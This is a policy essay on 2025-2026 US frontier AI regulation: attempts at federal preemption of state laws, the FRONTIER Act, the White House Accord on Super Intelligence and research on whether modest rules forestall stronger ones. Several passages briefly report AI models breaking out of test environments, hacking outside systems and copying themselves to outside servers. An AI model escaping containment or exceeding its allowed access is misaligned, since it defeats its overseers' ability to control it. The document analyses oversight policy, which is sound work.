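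Illinois's audit requirement could still be delayed or cancelled before the first audit takes place. Companies have until 2028 to ask for a delay, as European companies did with the high-risk rules, and Congress could override the law without the state's consent.

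## Attempts to replace state laws with one federal standard

Congress can override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois by passing its own, and some members have been trying to do so since 2025. A federal law can set a floor, which is a national minimum that any state may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, even if federal law demands very little.

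Under a federal floor, companies in a state have to meet whichever is stricter, the federal rule or the state's, while under a federal ceiling they have to meet only the federal rule. If Congress had adopted SB 53 as a ceiling in the summer of 2026, Illinois would have lost its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline, and neither state could have passed anything stricter later. A ceiling would be the most direct way for a modest rule to block stronger ones, because it would do so even if nobody became complacent. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a floor nor a ceiling.

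### The ten-year ban and the executive order

The first attempt would have blocked state AI laws without setting a federal safety rule to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to develop or use. A compromise version shortened the ban to five years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

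No state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk at the time, so on that subject the moratorium would have blocked only future laws. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws within the next year.

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, and it withheld part of the federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws were "onerous" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

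An executive order cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days. To override state laws, the administration needed a court ruling or a statute. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. By late November neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling.

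Colorado changed its law anyway. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 act, a broad law against discrimination by automated systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have led legislators to act sooner, but Colorado had already postponed the 2024 act in 2025, before Trump's order, so there was plenty of opposition within the state too.

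### The Great American AI Act

The federal offer became much more serious on 4 June 2026, when two House members published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favoured more oversight of AI. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Trahan said Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the bill.

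The draft copied some of SB 53's disclosure duties almost word for word but went further. Large developers would have needed a licensed outside body to assess every six months whether they followed their own safety frameworks and whether their safety measures were adequate. The Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for the frameworks. Companies would have had to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system on $100 million a year, up from $15 million, and that state attorneys general could have helped enforce it.

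In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office wrote that the bill would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It listed other state laws that the bill would preempt, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between the laws to be federalized and those to be preempted.

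It was unclear how many other laws the draft would override. Bullock notes that the phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law. He thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat. The court found that the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same reasoning, a state law that protects children from chatbots might be overridden if companies could comply only by training their models differently, even though the draft was supposed to leave rules on the use of AI in place.

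Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed parts of the draft bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws.

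### The FRONTIER Act and the offer of a floor

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier safety part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would strengthen controls by letting the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

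The bill would also require two levels of audit. A company that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million would need an annual compliance audit. One that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed assessor to report at least every six months on whether its safety measures were adequate. The assessor would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

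Under the bill, a model is acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass the test while being quite dangerous. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the power to halt a release but objected that companies eager to release a model would make this judgement first.

The limit on states is narrower than in June but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage them, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets of this limit, though a state might argue that duties already in force are not "new". The audit clause also covers any state requirement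 to get approval before releasing a model, which would rule out state licensing. A ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, might survive because it does not clearly fall into any of the three areas.

The ban on state rules would apply at once, but companies would have up to a year to publish the required federal frameworks. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and the biggest companies would have up to a year after it licensed the first assessor before they needed one. ARI expects the market for assessors to take years to set up. If the ban does cover SB 53, then while companies were still preparing their federal frameworks, California could not enforce the state law's requirement that they follow one.

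The regulator could raise the law's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, which would exempt more companies, but could not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and states could not impose their own audit or reporting requirements in the meantime.

Some supporters of regulation thought the exchange was now worth making. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. According to a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment. The bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would almost certainly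 have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not cover.

The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that. In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that this bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

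On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Targeted News Service reported that day that the full text would be released later.

| Proposal | Limit on states | Federal rules in return | Position by early December 2026 |
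|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years, later five, covering most AI rules | No safety rules | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | No safety rules | No court ruling |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three years, covering rules on AI development | Frameworks, incident reports, six-monthly audits | Draft, never introduced in that form |
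| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent, covering three areas | Similar duties plus emergency orders | In committee |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Override of state laws, extent unsettled | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block models | No known text |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Weaker state laws give way | Updated FRONTIER Act | Summary only |

A federal floor may be hard to apply, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, but mostly requires a report only after harm has occurred. The June draft gave them 15 days but required reports even without harm. Broadband Breakfast lists among the unanswered questions which of these would count as "more protective", or whether a company should meet the stricter half of each.

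### The case for binding the states and the case against

The best-known criticism of a weak national standard predates all three state laws. In June 2025 Amodei wrote a newspaper article opposing the moratorium and calling for federal transparency rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) replied in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They agreed that companies should disclose more, but argued that a law that required basic disclosure and stopped states from going further would be as harmful as no regulation, because it would make the industry look responsible and let it carry on as before.

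They cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, when campaigners wanted to ban police from using it, several technology companies switched from opposing regulation to supporting mild versions of it. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that relied on optional audits and consultation. This is a fair example of companies promoting a weak law when they fear a strong one. But the law didn't stop King County, which includes Seattle, from banning its own agencies from using the technology in 2021. A weak law does much more damage if it also prevents governments from passing better ones.

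Brennan and colleagues' comparison with "none" depends on whether "none" means the moratorium on state laws or leaving the states alone. A federal disclosure law that bars stricter state rules is probably slightly better than the moratorium, which offered no disclosure in return. It could be much worse than leaving the states alone, since Illinois has shown that a state will add audits if it can. The damage would also grow over time, because the federal law would block whatever states might have passed after the next accident.

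ARI argued in a memo that SB 53 is a good first step for California but would be inadequate as a federal standard. ARI said that, as a national rule, the law would lack routine checks on what companies do, a minimum standard for their promises, an easy way to update it and any power to respond to an emergency.

The same text can be acceptable as a state law and bad as a federal one because Congress is slower to update its laws. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can return to SB 53 when it wants. Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree that it should. The FRONTIER Act answers three of ARI's four objections fairly well, with audits, minimum standards and emergency orders, but it does poorly on the fourth, updating.

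Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that Congress should override all state AI regulation because one state's view of how much risk to accept may not match the country's. They also doubted that states had the money and expertise to enforce such technical laws. Kevin Frazier, who opposed the RAISE Act, likewise wanted a uniform federal system.

Salib, who summarised these arguments in his defence of the RAISE Act, accepted that uniform federal rules are usually better. But he thought preemption in 2025 would solve a problem that did not exist, because one state law cannot create a patchwork of conflicting rules, and other states could copy it more easily than write their own. If bad or conflicting laws did spread, Congress could still override them later. He also did not expect a federal safety law soon, so a ban on state laws would leave the country without any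 AI safety law.

Events have mostly supported Salib. Three states now have closely related frontier laws, and Congress still has not passed one. However, the copying between states that he expected also led New York to drop much of the bill he was defending. He also did not foresee how much the federal government's attitude would change. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether.

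Bullock considers that episode the best reason for a federal law, because the government was improvising a licensing system from powers meant for other purposes, with no proper process for the company. He also doubts that states can run good audits. Companies pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, so auditors may compete for clients by being lenient. He thinks only a federal agency has the resources to write and enforce rules that prevent this. Obernolte and Trahan argue more broadly for a federal law in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, saying that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

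Yet Bullock concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written. He would accept a one-for-one exchange, in which Congress replaced the states' transparency, audit and reporting rules with better federal ones. But he worried that the draft would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the dangers may be more obvious. Trahan's office argued that the ban's three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. That is possible, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could also extend the ban.

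I find the argument for federal capacity much stronger than the argument about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety, because a company that complies with SB 53 already does most of what New York and Illinois require. But a federal agency can license auditors and issue emergency orders without stopping states from requiring more, so the capacity argument supports a federal law, though not necessarily one that overrides stricter state laws.

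### Whether a modest law has blocked a stronger one

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so no modest federal law has blocked a stronger state law. The blocking so far has come from the states. California's SB 53 overrides local rules, and Governor Hochul used it as the replacement for New York's stronger bill. Colorado's retreat is a different case because the federal pressure came from a lawsuit, not from a weak national standard.

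Companies and officials have sometimes cited modest rules as a reason not to add others. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the European code in place of the state's own requirements, and New York's industry group wanted the state to match SB 53. But in the federal debate, supporters of preemption have mostly complained that states were regulating too much, and they don't seem to think the danger is under control. Trump called the state laws onerous in his order. Obernolte and Trahan praised the work of California, New York and Illinois before proposing to replace it with a stricter federal standard.

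Reactions to the stricter bill give the clearest hint of complacency. Bullock reports that many people thought the June draft's transparency and audit rules would add little, because three states already had similar ones. He thinks they were mistaken, since the state laws do not set minimum standards or license auditors. Their reaction suggests that a modest law can reduce interest in a stronger one, even among people who follow the subject closely. Safety groups also had existing state laws to protect. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI wanted federal safeguards, but opposed a bill that contained some because it would have taken powers away from the states.

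The evidence for the ratchet is better here. Obernolte supported a moratorium with no safety rules in 2025, then co-wrote a bill with audits and emergency shutdowns in 2026. The state laws supplied much of the bill's text, and they gave companies that dislike dealing with several states a reason to accept a federal law. Without them, Obernolte would have had less to offer in exchange for preemption. But the change also followed Mythos Preview and growing alarm about cyberattacks, and the November revision followed an election. The state laws probably had more influence on what Congress wrote than on whether it wanted to act.

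The campaign for preemption also shows that many opponents of regulation believe in the ratchet. No state had a catastrophic risk law when supporters sought a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025, so as a response to such laws, the ban made sense only if they expected the first few to lead to many more. Bullock, who wants stronger controls, agrees that the three state laws "were always meant to lay the foundation" for later ones. This shared belief does not prove that the ratchet works, and the moratorium's supporters may have feared fifty separate laws more than one law that kept getting stricter. But it is evidence against the idea that the industry sees modest laws mainly as an easy way to avoid strong ones. Companies that thought so would have had little reason to fight SB 53, unless they could get the same protection from a federal law that required even less.

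## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, while Congress argued over a federal law, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary promises by the companies. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have set mandatory safety standards for frontier developers. Cruz gave reasons other than the accord, and the Senate's talks on a safety law had stalled before the signing, so the timing alone does not show that the accord forestalled a law. The Speaker of the House provided better evidence that afternoon.

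### What the six companies promised

"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, although the White House later listed SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk runs both companies. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 White House commitments but not this accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

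- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them

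Large banks check their own risks in a similar way, but they also answer to regulators. No agency enforces the accord, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. A company that falsely told investors it had hired an auditor might be sued for deceiving them, but nobody can use the accord to make it hire one.

Trump called the accord morally binding. When a reporter asked him why the technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

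### How the accord compares with a state law

The accord is a modest rule, and in most respects it asks for less than the state disclosure laws.

| Subject | Accord | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | Every large frontier developer | Every large frontier developer |
| Safety plan | Controls that each company designs | Published framework that the company must follow | Published framework that the company must follow |
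| Outside audit | Yes, at no set interval | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Who sees the audit | A committee of the board | Not applicable | The public, in redacted form |
| Incident reports to a government | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The accord has some advantages on paper. Its evaluator assesses whether a company's controls work, while an Illinois auditor only has to check whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. The accord also covers models that break into other systems, even if nobody dies and the damage is small. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, which is probably why the accord mentions hacking.

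The accord's main weakness is that the findings can stay inside the company. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring would miss a model copying itself to an outside server. Under the accord, the evaluator tells the board committee, which should have the problem fixed. If the committee postpones the repair until after a product launch, the government and the public may never hear about it. In Illinois, the company would have to publish a summary of the audit.

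### The bill that Cruz blocked

The blocked bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Its sponsor, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, had said in 2023 that the country needed more than voluntary pledges. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

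These would have been stronger controls than any state had passed, though the bill was looser than state law on incident reporting. It gave companies 30 days to report most incidents, twice as long as California allows, and 72 hours to report those that posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. Senators often make these requests to draw attention to a bill, knowing that someone will object, so Warner's bill had little chance of passing that day with or without the accord.

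According to Roll Call, Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily while the United States was competing with China. He also said he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. The accord was not among the reasons Roll Call reported.

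The order of events also makes the accord an unlikely cause. Cruz objected while the executives were at the White House, and the administration published the text later that day. The Senate talks were already in trouble. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. Before dawn on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar's talks were at a standstill and that their bill would get no committee vote before the election.

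The shared date is therefore mostly a coincidence. Senators were about to leave Washington until after the midterms, so Warner had few chances left to make his request. The summer's AI break-ins had also put the White House and the Senate under pressure to respond.

### Who used the accord as an answer

House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch with Trump and the executives, then spoke to reporters outside the White House. He pushed back on calls for regulation and would not commit to writing a bill. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but did not say what a law should contain. The Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on, so his position mattered more to the chances of legislation than one objection in the Senate.

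This is what the complacency claim predicts, since a powerful legislator answered a question about law by pointing to a voluntary measure. But Johnson was unlikely to bring up a bill that Trump opposed, and he did not say that the accord made a law unnecessary. The accord gave him a reply to questions about legislation, which made it easier to do nothing, but there is little sign that it changed his mind.

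David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, judged that Sacks was treating the job as done. Sacks was already a critic of AI regulation, so his response is also weak evidence that the accord reassured anyone who had been worried.

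The legislators who wanted mandatory rules kept asking for them. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for record stock market listings would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. In an article published that day, Josh Hawley, the Republican who had proposed licensing in 2023, called for mandatory testing before release. Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing his bill.

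Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, came closest to being undecided. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem and described the talks as a way of "getting the process started", perhaps through self-regulation and some kind of certification. That supports the ratchet claim a little, because he saw self-regulation as a beginning. But he was not running for re-election, so he won't be in the Senate to vote on any later measures.

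If the accord forestalled a law, it probably did so after September. Cruz had said that his committee could take up his bill only in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. By early December, he and Klobuchar still had not published a text. The accord may have reduced the pressure on them, but it had not caused their talks to stall, and Democrats had a reason to wait until the majorities they had just won took office.

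### From a possible law to a list of deadlines

The first evidence that the accord could lead to stronger controls is its statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to do this, but the article named no official working on it and may have been based only on that statement.

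The accord does not commit anyone to propose a rule, so it promises less about future regulation than the 2023 commitments did. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies intended those commitments to last until regulation replaced them.

Within days, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow the accord through. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

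On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
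| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the accord |

Deadlines make broken promises easier to spot than the vague wording of 2023 did. Outsiders can tell whether a company hired an auditor by December 31, provided that the company says whom it hired.

The commitments are still weak where they would matter most. As Stan notes, the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. The standards due in January are internal, so each company writes its own. The wording on the board committee is only that a company "will aim" to hold the meeting, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post.

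The December meeting made a voluntary scheme more specific but gave the government no power to stop or change anything. That is some movement in the direction the ratchet claim predicts, and it took about two months. The Biden administration took about three months to go from its pledges to an order that bound companies.

### The case against the accord and the case for it

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the most direct criticism in an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

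The December deadlines do not resolve his point. One company could decide to test each new model for a month and another for an afternoon, and both would have minimum internal standards. An evaluator could truthfully report that each company's controls worked as designed, but would need an outside standard to say that an afternoon was too short.

On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report added to the doubts about the accord because two of its four layers consist of a company's own staff and controls, which can fail in the same way if executives ignore warnings. The board committee is supposed to guard against this, but it depends on what the staff and auditors tell it.

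The companies' leaders welcomed the accord in different terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", which fits his earlier call for mandatory testing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

Zuckerberg and Huang were describing a benefit the companies would get from the accord. That isn't necessarily safety-washing, because a company that hires a demanding auditor and fixes the problems the auditor finds has earned some trust. But the companies could get much of the benefit from the day of the ceremony, when none of them yet had a deadline for hiring an auditor.

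Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The best practical argument for this approach is that a voluntary scheme is quicker to adopt and easier to revise than a law.

The argument about speed has some force. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing, while the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028. Congress has been discussing a frontier law since 2023 without passing one. But a company can hire an auditor in December and not receive findings for a long time, so the accord's lead over Illinois may be smaller than it looks.

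The accord is easy to revise, which helps only if the companies strengthen it. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, so they could respond to a new danger within weeks, whereas California's legislature has to pass a bill to change the state's definition of an incident. But the companies could also loosen the accord without a legislative vote, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their safety frameworks.

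### What 2027 could show

The deadlines provide an early but limited test. By February it should be clear whether the six companies have named their auditors and whether the White House objects if one of them has not. Full compliance would show that the accord changes what companies do, but not whether the accord makes a law more or less likely. If a company missed a deadline and the White House ignored it, that would be a bad sign both for the accord's effect on companies and for the chances of a law.

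An auditor's first serious finding would reveal more. If a company delayed a model because of it, the accord would have worked as a control even without legal force. If the company ignored the finding and it leaked, legislators would have the kind of evidence that supporters of modest rules hope for, though it would have come from a leak rather than from the accord itself.

The new Congress is the main test. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported that in early October industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress, so some may have signed the accord partly to have an answer ready for it. Democrats will now run the committees, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship he held when he objected. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a law needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

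What those Republicans say about the accord will therefore be better evidence than what Warner or Sacks says. If several who had seemed open to a law vote against it because the companies already have auditors, the accord will have prevented it. If they support a bill that adds an outside standard and penalties to the four layers, arguing that the companies have already agreed to most of it, the accord will have led to stronger controls. A new accident could produce such a bill by itself, so it would help to see whether the drafters used the accord's terms or the auditors' reports.

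A law that made the accord binding could still weaken the rules overall. Cruz insists that a federal standard deal with state laws, and the administration has tried to override them since 2025. If Congress gave the four layers legal force but stopped states from requiring more, Illinois would lose its published audits and get audits that only a board committee sees.

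## Experiments and polls on whether modest measures reduce demand for stronger ones

We can't observe what would have happened in California without SB 53, so the political record can't show how much the law changed the demand for stronger controls. Researchers can create the missing comparison in an experiment by dividing people at random, telling only one group about a modest measure, and asking everyone whether they want a stronger one. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from hearing about the measure.

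The best experiments on this subject are about the environment, and there seem to be no published experiments on the same question for AI. The environmental experiments show that a modest measure can reduce demand for a stronger one, sometimes by a lot, but the effect can also disappear or reverse.

### Voluntary promises by a whole industry

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict rules by voluntarily adopting mild ones. The experiments were run on voters, activists and government officials, since all three groups demand environmental rules.

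One sample of activists was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, who took the survey in late 2013. For a second sample, Malhotra and colleagues co-sponsored an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change and later emailed 10,710 of the signers. About 16% clicked through. The team also surveyed a sample of the American public and two samples of government officials.

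Respondents read short arguments for and against a strict government rule and said whether they supported it. They then said whether they would support the rule if every company in the industry had voluntarily taken a smaller step. In another scenario, only half the companies had taken the step. The step was shallow in some versions and deep in others.

| Strict government rule | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
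|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% of them |
| 60 miles per gallon for all new cars by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban on genetically modified food | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Ban on neonicotinoid insecticides, which may harm bees | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
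| Ban on plastic packaging for food and drink | 30% recycled plastic | 70% recycled plastic |
| Ban on wind turbines where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the shallow steps were very small. For example, American law already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020. A promise of 40 went only a little further, although it applied to every car rather than to the average.

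All three groups became less likely to want the strict rule. Malhotra (2019), a summary for general readers, reports simulations of the political outcome. The side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases when no company took a voluntary step, 16% when every company took a shallow step, and 4% when every company took a deep one. Steps by only half the companies made little difference.

These percentages are not shares of respondents, and they make the change in opinion look bigger than it was. If a rule needs a majority and support falls from 52% to 48%, the rule fails even though only one person in 25 has changed sides. Judging opinion by whether a rule would pass is fair for legislation, where a few votes often decide the result, but it does not show that most respondents lost interest in regulation.

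The number of companies that joined mattered more than the size of the step. In a 2017 version of the paper, the effect appeared only when nearly all companies in an industry joined, while in the published article it was strongest when all of them did. So a few holdouts probably weaken the effect but may not remove it.

The experiments suggest that the early AI pledges may not have been harmless. Nearly all the leading American developers signed the 2023 White House commitments, so those commitments resemble the experimental scenario with the biggest effect. A modest law might reassure people even more than a pledge, because it covers every company above its thresholds, including those that wouldn't join voluntarily. But the experiments tested only voluntary steps, and people may react differently to a law.

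They may also overstate what happened with AI. The survey told respondents to assume that the companies would keep their promises, which few people would assume about AI companies. It also described the voluntary step immediately before asking about the strict rule, whereas most voters have probably never heard of SB 53. Repeating a question after giving people new information can hint that they should change their answer, and the team ran separate checks for this. The results for officials and activists still deserve weight, because one might expect a small concession to satisfy these groups least.

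### When it pays a company to regulate itself

A company may want a modest rule even if it cares about neither safety nor its public image. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) presents a mathematical model of a company, a regulator and an activist who can start a boycott. Regulation is costly to administer, so the regulator would prefer the company to act voluntarily, while the company would prefer that nobody act. Each may therefore wait to see whether the other acts first.

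The published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that allowing companies to regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delays. If no regulator is active, a company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the company. If a regulator is active, the company regulates itself to prevent public regulation.

The table shows the basic calculation with invented numbers, leaving out the boycott and the waiting. A strict government rule would cost the company $100 million. A voluntary programme costs $20 million, which the company does not get back if the government acts anyway.

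| Invented figures | No programme | Programme that convinces the government | Programme that mostly fails to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of the strict rule | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Expected cost of the strict rule | $50 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| Total expected cost | $50 million | $30 million | $55 million |

The company gains if the programme costs less than the cost of the strict rule multiplied by the reduction in the rule's probability. With these numbers, the programme has to make the strict rule at least 20 percentage points less likely. The company will look for the cheapest programme that achieves this, and in the Stanford experiments a shallow step by everyone had most of the effect of a deep one.

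A company that spends $20 million gets little for it if its rivals refuse to take part, and each rival would prefer to let the others pay. Joint pledges partly solve this problem, and a modest law does so better because no company can opt out. Companies might therefore support a weak law for the same reason they support a joint pledge, although many AI companies fought SB 53.

A modest measure can forestall a stricter one without anyone being misled. Suppose a regulator values a strict rule at $100 million and would spend $50 million writing and enforcing it, for a net benefit of $50 million. If a voluntary programme already provides $60 million of the benefit, the strict rule would add only $40 million, which is less than it would cost, so a sensible regulator would not adopt it. The public gets $60 million of benefit with no administrative cost, instead of $50 million after costs.

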